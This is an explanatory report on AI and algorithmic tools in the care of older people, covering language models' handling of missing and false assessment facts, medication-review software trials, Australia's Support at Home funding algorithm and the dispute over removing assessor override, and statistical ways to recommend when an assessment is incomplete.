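Letting the models work through the problem at length before answering ("reasoning") made a very large difference, and GPT-5.5 made few errors at its maximum setting. But the models tended to favour the fuller case, even when the added fact settled nothing. With high reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 made nearly twice as many errors when the fact was added to the unsettled case. In care planning, the same tendency could lead a model to treat a long assessment with one decisive gap as complete, and to ask more questions about a short one that already settles the matter.

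Watanabe and colleagues did not tell the models how to make the judgement, because they wanted to see whether the models would make it unprompted. For a frailty index, relying on the models to do this is unnecessary, since a few lines of ordinary code can compute both limits.

Telling a model that information may be missing is a weaker safeguard. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, on 500 medical exam questions with added warnings of increasing strength. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, which is reasonable because the questions had not changed. Its stated confidence was slightly below its accuracy, but across the models as a group, confidence did not follow accuracy.

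The researchers also replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", and some models kept choosing wrong answers with high confidence. This error differs from overlooking a missing fact, because the question still contained everything needed to work out the answer. Afrasyab tested for that more directly by deleting the patient's description from 100 exam questions and adding an option for "not enough information". The models still picked a definite answer in 10% to 20% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, the most careful model in the conversations, had the highest rate, although the margins of error overlap.

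### False facts

A false assessment result is harder to notice than a missing one. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examines how language models respond to false medical evidence and includes a two-step defence. The first prompt asks a model to flag claims in the text that contradict established medical knowledge, and the second asks for an answer that takes the flagged claims into account. This check could catch a claim that a poison cures dementia, but not a Timed Up and Go result of 9 seconds for a man who took 19, because both times are plausible. Only another fact about the same man, such as a note that he needs two people to help him stand, could reveal the error.

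Mistaken opinions in the input can also do harm. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave models either an expert's reasoning or deliberately misleading reasoning from a simulated clinician, and both could steer the models' advice. An assessor's confident but wrong remark that a patient "just needs encouragement" might similarly steer a care plan.

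The experiments described here used exam questions, invented or published cases, health conversations and short case descriptions written to fit clinical scores. None removed or altered an answer in a real older person's geriatric assessment, for example by deleting the questions about falls from a completed interRAI assessment or reversing the answer about bathing, to check whether the care plan changed or included a warning. Watanabe and colleagues came closest, because CHADS₂, like many geriatric scores, has items, points and a cut-off. The 11-patient pilot would have had the right material for such a test.

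### Medication reviews of real patients

Medication is the part of a care plan where a language model has been compared with professionals on real patients. In *Conducting Medication Reviews* (2026), ten Hoope, Marongiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo guidelines on polypharmacy and the data from 51 reviews that a geriatric specialist and a hospital pharmacist had already done for older people.

The professionals suggested 183 changes and the model suggested 202, but agreement was only 27.7%. The model found 19 valid changes that the professionals had missed, but 84 of its suggestions were incorrect. The paper reports the incorrect share as 33.7%, which would imply a total of about 249 suggestions. Out of the model's 202 suggestions, the share is 42%.

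GPT-4 Turbo was good at organising information, and it linked 86.4% of diagnoses to the right medicines. It did much worse at choosing laboratory targets to suit the patient, and 46.7% of them were appropriate. The geriatric assessment should change these targets, because a blood-sugar target that makes sense for a fit person of 65 may be too strict for a frail person of 88. The model had the same primary data as the professionals, so many of its mistakes probably came from bad reasoning rather than bad input.

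The model dates from November 2023, and several generations of stronger models have followed. The share of incorrect suggestions may well be lower now, but the study does not show by how much. The model's 19 useful extra changes are also a reason to use such a model as a second reader, if someone has time to reject its other suggestions.

### SENATOR and advice that doctors did not follow

Better advice helps a patient only if someone acts on it. SENATOR was a fixed-rule program for checking older hospital patients' medicines, tested in six European hospitals between 2016 and 2018. According to the trial protocol, *The effect of SENATOR*, staff entered each patient's history, prescriptions, test results, and cognitive and functional status. The software then checked for harmful interactions and applied STOPP and START, two published sets of rules on which medicines older people should usually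 stop or start. It put a report in the patient's record, which the doctors could use or ignore.

The trial randomised 1,537 patients. Within 14 days, 24.5% of those with a SENATOR report had a probable or certain adverse drug reaction, compared with 24.8% of those without one. Doctors followed only about 15% of the advice, so the trial is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had followed more.

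In *Computer-generated STOPP/START recommendations for hospitalised older adults* (Dalton, Curtin and colleagues, 2020), a pharmacist and a doctor reviewed 925 recommendations that software had made for 204 patients in Cork. They judged 244 to be irrelevant or potentially harmful and another 320 to be of possibly low relevance. One STOPP rule, for instance, advises against benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, for people at risk of falls. That is sound general advice, but stopping them during an acute illness can cause withdrawal symptoms. The software could therefore apply a rule at the wrong time even when all its information about the patient was correct.

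Low relevance doesn't explain all the poor uptake. The remaining 361 recommendations were 39% of the total, so doctors who ignored everything else could still have followed far more than 15%. Interviews with staff pointed to other causes, including work pressure in a busy hospital and doctors' differing levels of experience. The researchers suggested that some doctors may have seen long-term medicines as the family doctor's responsibility. In an earlier trial at a single hospital, a doctor explained similar recommendations to colleagues in person, and they followed more than 80%. The GAIN trial in cancer care found a comparable gap between sending oncologists the results and having a team act on them.

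*STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people*, which presents the third version of the rules, describes the later OPERAM trial as an improvement because doctors followed at least one recommendation for about 62% of patients. That figure can't be compared directly with SENATOR's 15%, which is the share of recommendations followed. If each patient gets four or five recommendations, as in Cork, and doctors follow each with a probability of 15%, about half of patients will have at least one followed. OPERAM's doctors may have followed recommendations somewhat more often than SENATOR's, but not four times as often.

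Even good uptake might not prevent much harm. Lauretani, Testa and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults*, conclude that reviewing and stopping medicines improves prescribing quality, but that the evidence for benefits such as fewer deaths or hospital admissions is of low or very low certainty. These benefits would be just as uncertain if a language model matched the professionals perfectly.

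### The American Geriatrics Society's position

In July 2026 the American Geriatrics Society published what it calls the first position statement on generative AI in the care of older people. *Generative AI in the care of older adults* (Bharija, Khan and Pavon, 2026) says that these systems should support clinical judgement and personal care without replacing them. The statement calls for a clinician to oversee their use, for validation in older people using outcomes that matter at their age, and for monitoring before, during and after the systems are introduced. The recommendations also cover transparency, documentation and privacy (American Geriatrics Society, *AGS Releases New Position Statement on Generative AI*, 2026).

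Bharija and colleagues list errors of omission and over-reliance on automation as risks. They also warn that functional and cognitive assessment of people with several diseases may be under-represented in training data. These are good reasons for oversight, but they also make it difficult. A care manager who knows the patient can spot a spouse's diagnosis in the patient's plan within seconds, but needs longer to notice that the plan never mentions falls, because that requires going back to the assessment.

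## Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool: home-care funding set by algorithm

In 2016 the state of Arkansas began using software to set home-care hours for disabled and older people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until then, nurses had assessed each person with an interRAI questionnaire and used their own judgement to decide the hours. Nurses still asked the questions, but the software now sorted people into groups by their answers, and each group had a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. People who lost hours sued, and the litigation showed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and wrongly left out problems linked to diabetes.

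In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the new method. A county judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice. That ruling was about procedure, so it did not settle whether the hours met people's care needs. Even without the two errors, the software could still have assigned people too few hours.

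Australia now uses a similar method nationally. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set the funding level for older people who apply for Support at Home, the government's home-care programme. The assessor who interviews them cannot change the result. The algorithm consists of fixed rules and a statistical formula, with no language model. In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, the health department says it is not aware of anyone using AI to conduct the assessments and has no plans to introduce it.

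### From the interview to a score

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a long digital questionnaire that assessors have used since July 2024. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026), which is more than 400 pages long, describes questions about illnesses, medicines, carers, memory, mood, social contact, the home, and everyday tasks such as shopping, handling money, washing and getting out of a chair. The questions on everyday tasks also cover who helps and whether the person's needs are met.

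Assessors can copy some answers from a person's previous assessment under an older form. This saves time but can carry over outdated information, as old diagnosis codes do in the electronic frailty index. Assessors also record how the interview took place. Over the phone, they can't watch a person get out of a chair and have to rely on the person's description.

The guide lists eleven validated instruments within the questionnaire.

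| Part of the interview | Instruments |
|---|---|
| Cognition | General Practitioner Assessment of Cognition, step 1 (for the person) and step 2 (for someone who knows them); Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, in two versions |
| Social contact | Duke Social Support Index (social interaction questions); Good Spirit, Good Life |
| Continence | Revised Urinary Incontinence Scale; Revised Faecal Incontinence Scale |
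| Mood | Patient Health Questionnaire-4; Geriatric Depression Scale |
| Mobility | de Morton Mobility Index, modified |

Few people, if any, would take all eleven instruments. Some of the cognitive tests are alternatives for different groups, and Good Spirit, Good Life is for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Other instruments appear only if an earlier answer suggests a problem, and assessors also need the person's consent to use the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. Assessors without clinical qualifications must involve a clinical colleague for some questions and cannot use certain instruments.

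### From the score to a funding level

The Australian Government's *Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) base the funding level on two scores and whether the person has "significant compounding factors", meaning other problems that make their care more complex. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48 and is higher for people who can do more alone. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36 and is higher for people who already have more of the help they need.

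The compounding factors come from six groups of questions, which cover cognition and medical problems, social contact, continence, carers, mood, and physical health and frailty. A regression formula weights each score and adds the results to determine whether the factors together count as significant.

This table summarizes the criteria. CHSP is the Commonwealth Home Support Programme, which provides basic services such as meals and cleaning but no individual budget.

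| Functional independence | Needs met | Level without significant compounding factors | Level with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Any score | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | CHSP | CHSP |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | CHSP | 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | 1 | 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | 2 | 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | 3 | 4 |
| 25–29 | 0–27 | 4 | 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | 5 | 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | 6 | 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | 7 | 8 |

Each level has an annual budget. Mable's *What do Support at Home classifications mean?*, a guide from a company that connects clients with care workers, covers the amounts that applied from November 2025. Rounded to the nearest dollar, they were:

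| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$ a year | 10,731 | 16,034 | 21,966 | 29,696 | 39,697 | 48,114 | 58,148 | 78,106 |

Suppose a woman of 84 has a functional independence score of 25 on a 48-point scale, a needs met score of 20 and significant compounding factors. She is at level 5 and receives A$39,697 a year. She told the assessor that she dresses herself, but a neighbour comes in most mornings to do up her buttons. If the correct answer would lower her functional independence score by one point, to 24, she belongs at level 8 and should receive A$78,106 a year, which is A$38,409 more.

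Her case is the most extreme in the table, but scoring 24 instead of 25 always changes the level by at least two. For someone with the same needs met score and no significant compounding factors, it raises the level from 4 to 7, which adds A$28,452. Such a small difference in function can have this large an effect because funding rises steeply at that boundary and the table uses separate needs met bands on each side of it.

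Measurement error near this cut-off can therefore change a person's funding substantially. Suppose the functional independence score had a standard error of 2 points, and the errors followed a bell curve. A woman with a true score of 23 would score at least 2 points too high in about 16% of assessments. With the other answers from the example, she would then get level 5 funding instead of level 8.

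The needs met score can also change the level without any change in the person's health. A man with a functional independence score of 22 and no significant compounding factors, whose daughter does most of what he needs, is at level 5 if his needs met score is 30. If his daughter moves away and the score drops to 22, he belongs at level 7, with A$18,451 more a year. This sensibly directs a limited budget to people who lack help. But a daughter who tells the assessor "we manage" can lower her father's funding, even if she is exhausted. The compounding factors also include questions about carers, but these can raise his level by only one.

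Version 2.5 of the department's guide, issued in June 2026, changed the guidance for the questions on who helps and whether needs are met. If assessors followed it, two people in identical circumstances could have received different levels because one was assessed in May and the other in July.

### What the formula can and cannot change

The compounding factors can raise the level by one at most, and they make no difference for someone with a functional independence score of 42 or more. A physically fit man with dementia may lose points for tasks such as handling money and taking medicines, but if he still scores 42, he goes to the basic programme however badly he does on the memory tests. He also goes there with a score of 38, whatever his memory results, if his wife's help gives him a needs met score of 31 or more.

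An opinion article in Aged Care Insite, an Australian trade publication, warns that the tool may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex care needs. The table shows one way this could happen even if every answer is correct. In that case, the fault would be in the rule, so a better memory test or a more careful assessor would not fix it.

The same article argues that each of the eleven instruments has an error rate and that these rates compound when the tool combines them. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this is true when every step has to be right, but errors partly cancel in a weighted sum. All the instruments except the mobility index belong to the question groups that supply the compounding factors. An error in the functional independence score can move a person by three levels, while the errors in these ten instruments can together move the same person by only one, if the tool uses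 them nowhere else in setting the level.

A difference of one level can still mean a lot of money, such as the A$19,958 a year between levels 7 and 8. Suppose a man with very low function and few of his needs met declines the continence questionnaire because he is too embarrassed to discuss incontinence. If his score would have made his compounding factors significant, he loses that amount by declining. The section of the Rules that defines the compounding factors does not specify how to count a skipped instrument.

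The level also affects access to other help. People in the CHSP class cannot get the Rules' highest category of home modifications, which is open to levels 1 to 8, and they do not qualify for the restorative care pathway, a short programme for regaining function. Someone wrongly placed in the CHSP class instead of level 1 can therefore miss out on a rebuilt bathroom or rehabilitation, as well as the level 1 budget.

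### A separate rule for the queue

People approved for Support at Home often have to wait for a place. A second algorithm puts them in one of four priority categories by adding up points.

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Needs ongoing home support urgently | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of it | 1 |
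| Has waited over six months and lives in a small rural town or a remote area | 1 |

Under the original Rules, five or more points meant urgent priority, four high, two or three medium, and one or none standard. Points did not depend on the funding level, so a man at level 8 who lived with his wife could have lower priority than a woman at level 1 who lived alone.

An urgent need counted for two of the five points required for urgent priority, so someone with an urgent need still had to get at least three more from the rest of the list. A person with no urgent need could reach five points from the other circumstances.

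In June 2026 a member of parliament raised the case of Greg, a constituent with motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement. Doctors expected him to live about another 12 months, but the department had rated him medium priority, according to Rebekha Sharkie's *Advocacy Changes Government Aged Care Priorities* (2026). His other circumstances are not public, but the points table can explain the rating. A man with an urgent need who lives with his wife in a city and has a clear mind and a secure home gets two points, unless he is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. Medium is the correct rating for that score, so rechecking his answers would not help him.

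Support at Home also has an end-of-life pathway, but Greg would not have qualified for it. It requires a life expectancy of three months or less, so people with a year to live had to join the ordinary queue. It also requires a score of 40 or less on a scale of general functioning, where 100 is normal. The pathway lasts at most 112 days, and under the original Rules nobody could receive it twice.

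Within days, health minister Butler promised to amend the priority rule to make motor neurone disease a specific condition warranting urgent priority (*Priority aged care support for Australians with MND*). The change was to apply retrospectively, and the government also ordered a rapid review of the priority mechanism, according to Aged Care Insite's *Gov’t fast-tracks aged care services for people with Motor Neurone Disease* (2026). The June user guide added a "progressive conditions indicator" to the health questions, possibly as part of the same change.

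Naming one disease was quick and helped people who had no time to wait, but it didn't change the points for people with other illnesses that progress as fast. A rule based on how quickly someone is likely to decline would cover them too, although assessors would find the likely rate of decline harder to establish than a diagnosis.

### What the trials tested

The department ran a three-month live trial of the IAT from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments, which it used to develop the classification system. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released part of this review under freedom of information law.

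Taylor Fry examined whether the trial data were fit for building a classification system. It did not review the modelling, and its scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker. The consultants gave their opinion mainly on a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. They considered it prudent to run a system this way for a period before full use, and urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

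The review therefore gives little support to how the government now uses the algorithm. The consultants said an "important consideration" in their opinion was that the department could keep a human making the final decision. They also understood that further testing would inform how much responsibility people kept.

The trial also collected little data from some instruments. Fewer than 3% of participants (at most 660 people) completed each of the two incontinence scales and the Geriatric Depression Scale. Taylor Fry thought most of the others probably did not meet the criteria for taking them. It is reasonable to give such scales only to people with a suspected problem, but this leaves less information about how these problems affect the care people need. Very few people took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests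 were. These instruments belong to the question groups that now supply the compounding factors.

In its response to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, the department has since cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

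The size of these datasets helps in estimating how many people will fall into each level and what the programme will cost. It does not show that level 5 funding covers the care a person at that level needs. To check this, the department would need to compare the algorithm's results with other evidence, such as the judgement of experienced clinicians or what later happens to the people it classifies. According to the article in Aged Care Insite, no studies have measured how well integrated assessments predict the services people use or their outcomes.

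David Pocock, an independent senator, raised the same objection in the Senate, telling officials that they had not given clinicians a set of results and had them assess the same people independently. According to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, an outside organisation had looked at the data used to develop the algorithm, but no outside professional had audited its results.

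The scientific basis of Australia's system for nursing homes is more clearly documented than that of its home-care system. The Australian Government's Rules cite a University of Wollongong population study as the source of the method for judging when compounding factors are significant in nursing homes, but the matching provisions for home care cite no study. The nursing-home factors are also much more specific. For some residents, they include the Rockwood frailty score and whether the person needs daily injections or complex wound care.

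Pocock's comparison would be fairly easy to carry out. Clinicians who do not know the algorithm's result could reassess a few hundred people, and researchers could record how often the clinicians' level differs from the algorithm's, by how much and in which direction. Two clinicians should assess each person, because clinicians will sometimes disagree with each other too.

The cut-offs can also be used to test whether the money helps. People with functional independence scores of 24 and 25 are very similar, but their budgets differ by at least two levels. If those who score 25 have more falls or enter nursing homes sooner, their funding is probably too low. If there is no difference, the extra money for people who score 24 may be doing little to prevent these outcomes. The comparison would be fair only if assessors did not adjust answers to move people across the cut-off, and only once both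 groups were receiving their funding.

### Reviews and corrections

Someone who disagrees with their level has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. Requests have risen almost sixfold, according to Liao, who writes for a consumer guide to aged care.

These reviews cannot show how often the algorithm sets the wrong level. People ask for a review when they think their funding is too low, so the reviewed cases should contain far more mistakes than the rest. Dividing the number of changed decisions by the number of all assessments would probably understate the error rate, because many people with a wrong level will not know it is wrong or will be too ill to challenge it, and hardly anyone will challenge a level that is too high.

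Each outcome is also ambiguous. A reviewer may change a level because new information has come in, even though the assessor recorded the original answers correctly. Someone may withdraw a request because an assessor has already fixed the problem, or because they have given up. A confirmed decision may mean only that the algorithm applied the rules correctly. Reviewers presumably have to follow the same table as everyone else, in which case a review can correct an answer but cannot help a person whose correct answers lead to too little funding.

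A government delegate can also request a correction when an assessment contains an error. The department's October 2025 guidance gave delegates 42 days from the original decision to do so. In June 2026 the department changed how errors could be corrected, as HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) reports. Assessors would be able to reopen and amend an assessment, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Experts in the sector called this a workaround.

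This helps the woman with the buttons, whose problem is a wrong answer, but not the man with dementia, whose answers are all correct. It could also lead assessors to adjust answers when they believe a client needs more money. They cannot change the funding level directly, but they can reopen the answers, and near a cut-off a single point may be enough to raise the level. Some clients would then get more suitable funding, but the department's data would become less reliable for checking and improving the algorithm.

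### The dispute over override

An assessor conducts the interview, and a delegate officially decides the funding level. But the law requires delegates to follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department says these criteria do not allow a level different from the algorithm's result.

The software still has an override button, but the department's guidance limits it to recommendations for residential care and for short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care. The guidance bars assessors from using it to move someone from one level to another, such as from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor overrides from 1 November 2025 and to raise improper ones with the assessors' employers, at first in a "supportive and educational" way.

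A Senate hearing was told that the government decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*. The department scheduled its email to branch directors about the updated manual for 31 October 2025, the day before the new system began.

The department's main argument is consistency. In its talking points for assessment organisations, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing says that the algorithm gives the same funding to people with similar characteristics and needs. If assessors could override the algorithm, a person's budget could depend on who assessed them. The department has also pointed out that money for aged care is limited. If assessors mostly used overrides to increase people's funding, as seems likely, the programme would cost more or other people would wait longer.

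The department also argues that clinical judgement still matters, because assessors use it when they choose instruments and record answers. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, similarly told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026).

Critics reply that an assessor may see that the result is wrong even when every answer is right. Pocock asked officials what assessors were for if they could not override the result and the algorithm did not use their qualitative input. The questionnaire has many boxes for notes, where an assessor might write that a man is safe at home only because a neighbour checks that he has turned off the stove, but a formula based on scores cannot use that information. The Medical Republic reports that some people have been assessed as needing less support than they were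 already receiving.

Equal treatment is a good reason to restrict individual discretion, but it does not show that the levels are right. The fixed table gives everyone with the same answers the same level, so if it gives too little to people with dementia, it does so consistently. The article in Aged Care Insite suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would. Checking this requires the comparison that Pocock asked for.

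The budget argument is also a better case for limiting total spending than for banning corrections to individual levels. The government could keep the total fixed and still let assessors move money towards people whose level is plainly too low, though others would then have to receive less or wait longer. Assessors might not choose the right people, and research on human correction of algorithms has produced mixed results.

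Removing override also removed evidence of where assessors disagree with the table. The department could recover this evidence by letting assessors record the level they would have chosen, without changing the funding. It would also learn whether different assessors disagree in the same cases. If objections clustered around people with dementia, for example, that would suggest a fault in the rule. Random objections would support the department's concern about inconsistency.

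### How open the algorithm is

In an email of 19 October 2025, before the system began, an official wrote that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". The official acknowledged that the Rules set out the functional and needs met parts but not the regression equations for the compounding factors, and added that the nursing-home algorithm was equally transparent.

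The email responded to a recommendation from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients. The commission wanted people affected by automated decisions to have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation. It also wanted agencies to publish their business rules and algorithms so independent experts could check them.

A year later, the Ombudsman found that the department had not complied with this recommendation or with another calling for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Without more transparency, the Ombudsman wrote, the tool was a "technological black box". The official used the phrase in a different sense. The algorithm is simple enough for an expert to understand, as the official said, but outsiders could not understand the part that the department had not published.

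The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. EconoTimes reports that the Ombudsman welcomed this but left open whether independent specialists could use it to work out people's levels. That is a demanding and useful standard for disclosure. Anyone who knows a person's two scores can use the Rules alone to narrow the result to two neighbouring levels, or to one level if the person's compounding factors do not count. To work out the exact level from the interview, they also need the scoring of each answer and the full regression formula.

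### The Ombudsman's report and the proposed changes

The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026. The human rights and age discrimination commissioners supported it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably.

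The report's finding is about how the department ran the system, including how it explained decisions and what assessors could do when a result seemed wrong. The report did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong result. Neither the report nor the 200,000 assessments can show whether the levels are too low.

The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The second ground is much wider than the first, because more funding would be in the interests of almost anyone on the programme. Unless the law defined it tightly, delegates could apply it inconsistently, which the department wants to avoid. The department noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex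 cases.

The Senate has considered a bill to restore human oversight. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives. Assessors still had no legal power to replace the algorithm's decisions when the Ombudsman reported in late October.

The government has instead promised a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. If reviewers can depart from the table, the route could help people whose answers are right but whose level is too low. It will add little to the corrections already possible if reviewers can only check the answers. The definition of "exceptional" also matters, because if the rule underfunds a large group, people in that group may not qualify for review.

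An independent review will examine the funding levels and the priority categories. Its report is due for publication in the first half of 2027, after the review route is expected to open. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* lists the assessment system as a possible subject for an audit. It says that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. The people waiting had not yet received a funding level or joined the queue for a place.

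## Ways to recommend when the assessment is uncertain or incomplete

Australia's funding algorithm assigns a single funding level no matter how uncertain the answers behind it are, and most fixed rules work the same way. When a score is known to be uncertain, a service can gather more information before acting or check whether the uncertainty would change its advice. If it would, the service can refer the decision to someone who knows more about the person.

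### Measuring again

If a service refers people who score 60 or above, and the score has a standard error of 4.5 points, a man with a true score of 63 will miss his referral in 25% of single assessments. Averaging two independent assessments divides the standard error by √2, to about 3.2 points, and lowers the chance of a missed referral to 17%. Lowering it to 5% takes about six assessments, which few services could afford.

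Repeating the assessment does not reduce systematic error. The last column of the table assumes that the assessor also scores him 4 points too low every time.

| Assessments averaged | Chance of a wrong result, random error only | Chance of a wrong result, random error and 4 points too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 59% |
| 2 | 17% | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 67% |
| 10 | 2% | 76% |

With the biased assessor, averaging makes the wrong result more likely, because the average settles around 59. A different assessor or test could reveal the bias. Even without bias, two assessments by the same assessor are seldom fully independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the two lowers the man's chance of a wrong result only to 20%.

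Second assessments are most useful near the cut-off. On this scale, with an average of 50 and an SD of 10, about 22% of people score within one standard error of 60, so a service could retest only them. It should retest people on both sides of the cut-off. If it retests only those it has turned away, and refers anyone who reaches 60 on either attempt, the man's chance of missing out falls to 6%, but someone with a true score of 57 gets an unnecessary referral 44% of the time instead of 25%. That may be acceptable for an exercise class, but not for a risky treatment.

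### Filling gaps for one patient

Researchers can exclude people who leave too many questions blank, but a clinic still has to advise them. *Dietary patterns and changes in frailty status*, which used a frailty index in Rotterdam, excluded anyone with fewer than 20 answers and imputed the remaining missing answers.

Sometimes the patient can't supply a missing answer. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes software that ran while patients were under anaesthetic and calculated their risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The team had to build further models to estimate the missing answers.

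The simplest approach is to fill each gap with the average or median of other patients' values. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, a protocol for a model that predicts blood clots, chooses the median partly because a more complex method would probably need extra models running live in the hospital. *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values* (Berkelmans, Read and colleagues, 2022) found that the median did about as well as complex methods in models of heart disease, except when the most important predictor, age, was deleted. But this approach misrepresents patients who are far from average. For example, it would assign a normal walking speed to a bedbound man who has no walking test result.

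Multiple imputation fills gaps in an assessment using the patient's other answers. The software draws many plausible values for each gap, makes a prediction from each completed record, and averages the predictions. Mertens (2026), in *On the use of missing data indicators and pattern submodels*, simulated a model with three predictors, two of which had gaps, and averaged predictions from 1,000 completed versions of the data. The 95% intervals contained the true risk about 95% of the time in every scenario. When Mertens filled each new patient's gaps with a single average, the intervals contained the true risk much less often.

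A clinic can seldom use multiple imputation in its full form. The method works best when it uses the outcome to estimate the missing answers, as Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, but a new patient's outcome is not yet known. A general practice could add the patient's record to the original research data, with the outcome blank, and run the imputation again, but it would need access to the records of hundreds or thousands of research participants every time it scored a patient.

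Regression imputation is a workable compromise. It uses an equation to estimate, say, grip strength from age, sex and walking speed, and developers can publish the equation with the model. Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend either regression imputation or pattern sub-models for models that have to run with missing data. However, regression imputation gives a single estimate without showing how uncertain it is. If walking speed is also missing, the software needs a second equation that doesn't use it.

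Pattern sub-models handle missing answers without filling them in. Developers fit a separate model for each combination of available answers, and the software picks the one that matches the patient's record. Two items that may be missing require four models, while ten require 1,024, and many of these will have too few patients. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), which used a health index built from medical records, found only 16 combinations, but the rarest had a single patient. In Mertens's simulations with 1,000 patients and 10% of values missing, fitting the full set of models failed in more than 90% of attempts. The method also has no model for a combination that first appears after the software is in use.

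Developers can also treat "not recorded" as a separate category and let the model learn what it predicts. This seems well suited to frailty, because people who cannot complete a walking test are often the frailest. But when Mertens simulated missing values that depended on the outcome, this approach pushed predictions towards 0% and 100% and raised the c-statistic above what the true risks would give. Mertens counts this as bias, because the true risks in the simulation depended only on the three predictors. In a clinic, some of the extra separation between patients could reflect real information about who is ill.

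But that information depends on local habits. If a hospital starts giving every patient a walking test, a missing result no longer means what it did in the development data. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* warns that such models may not transfer to places with different measurement practices.

### Showing what the missing answers could change

The range between the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers allow can be calculated without assumptions about those answers, but it is often too wide to determine a recommendation. For example, a woman with 6 known deficits and 8 missing answers in a 40-item frailty index could score anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

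A probability can be more useful, but it requires assumptions about the blank items. If they are independent and each is as likely to be a deficit as her answered items were (6 of 32), there is about a 46% chance that at least two are deficits, which would bring her score to the 0.20 cut-off or above. If each blank instead has a 50% chance of being a deficit, the chance of at least two deficits rises to 96%.

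The advice may be the same under both assumptions. If a missed physiotherapy referral is four times as bad as an unnecessary one, both estimates of her chance of being frail are well above the 20% needed for referral, so the service can refer her without knowing whether she is frail. It would still need the missing answers before using the same index to refuse her an operation.

The limits are also useful when software chooses among several results. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) describes how to determine which results remain possible when some inputs are unknown. In Australia, the man whose daughter helps him could belong at level 5, 6 or 7 if missing answers meant his needs met score could be anywhere from 20 to 30. Displaying all three levels would show the assessor how much those answers matter.

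Multiple imputation can also give a range. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which predicted survival in hospital patients with COVID-19, proposes reporting the spread of predictions alongside their average. The spread is usually narrower than the limits, but it can be misleadingly narrow if the patient's missing values are unlike those in the development data.

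### Asking the most useful next question

When there is time for one more question, it should be one whose answer could change the advice. The 82-year-old woman with two uncoded deficits has an eFI of 0.22, just below the cut-off of 0.24 for a medication review. Rechecking her diabetes could only remove a deficit, and she would count as mildly frail either way. Asking whether she has trouble getting out of a chair could add a deficit, which would raise her eFI to 9/36, or 0.25, and qualify her for a review.

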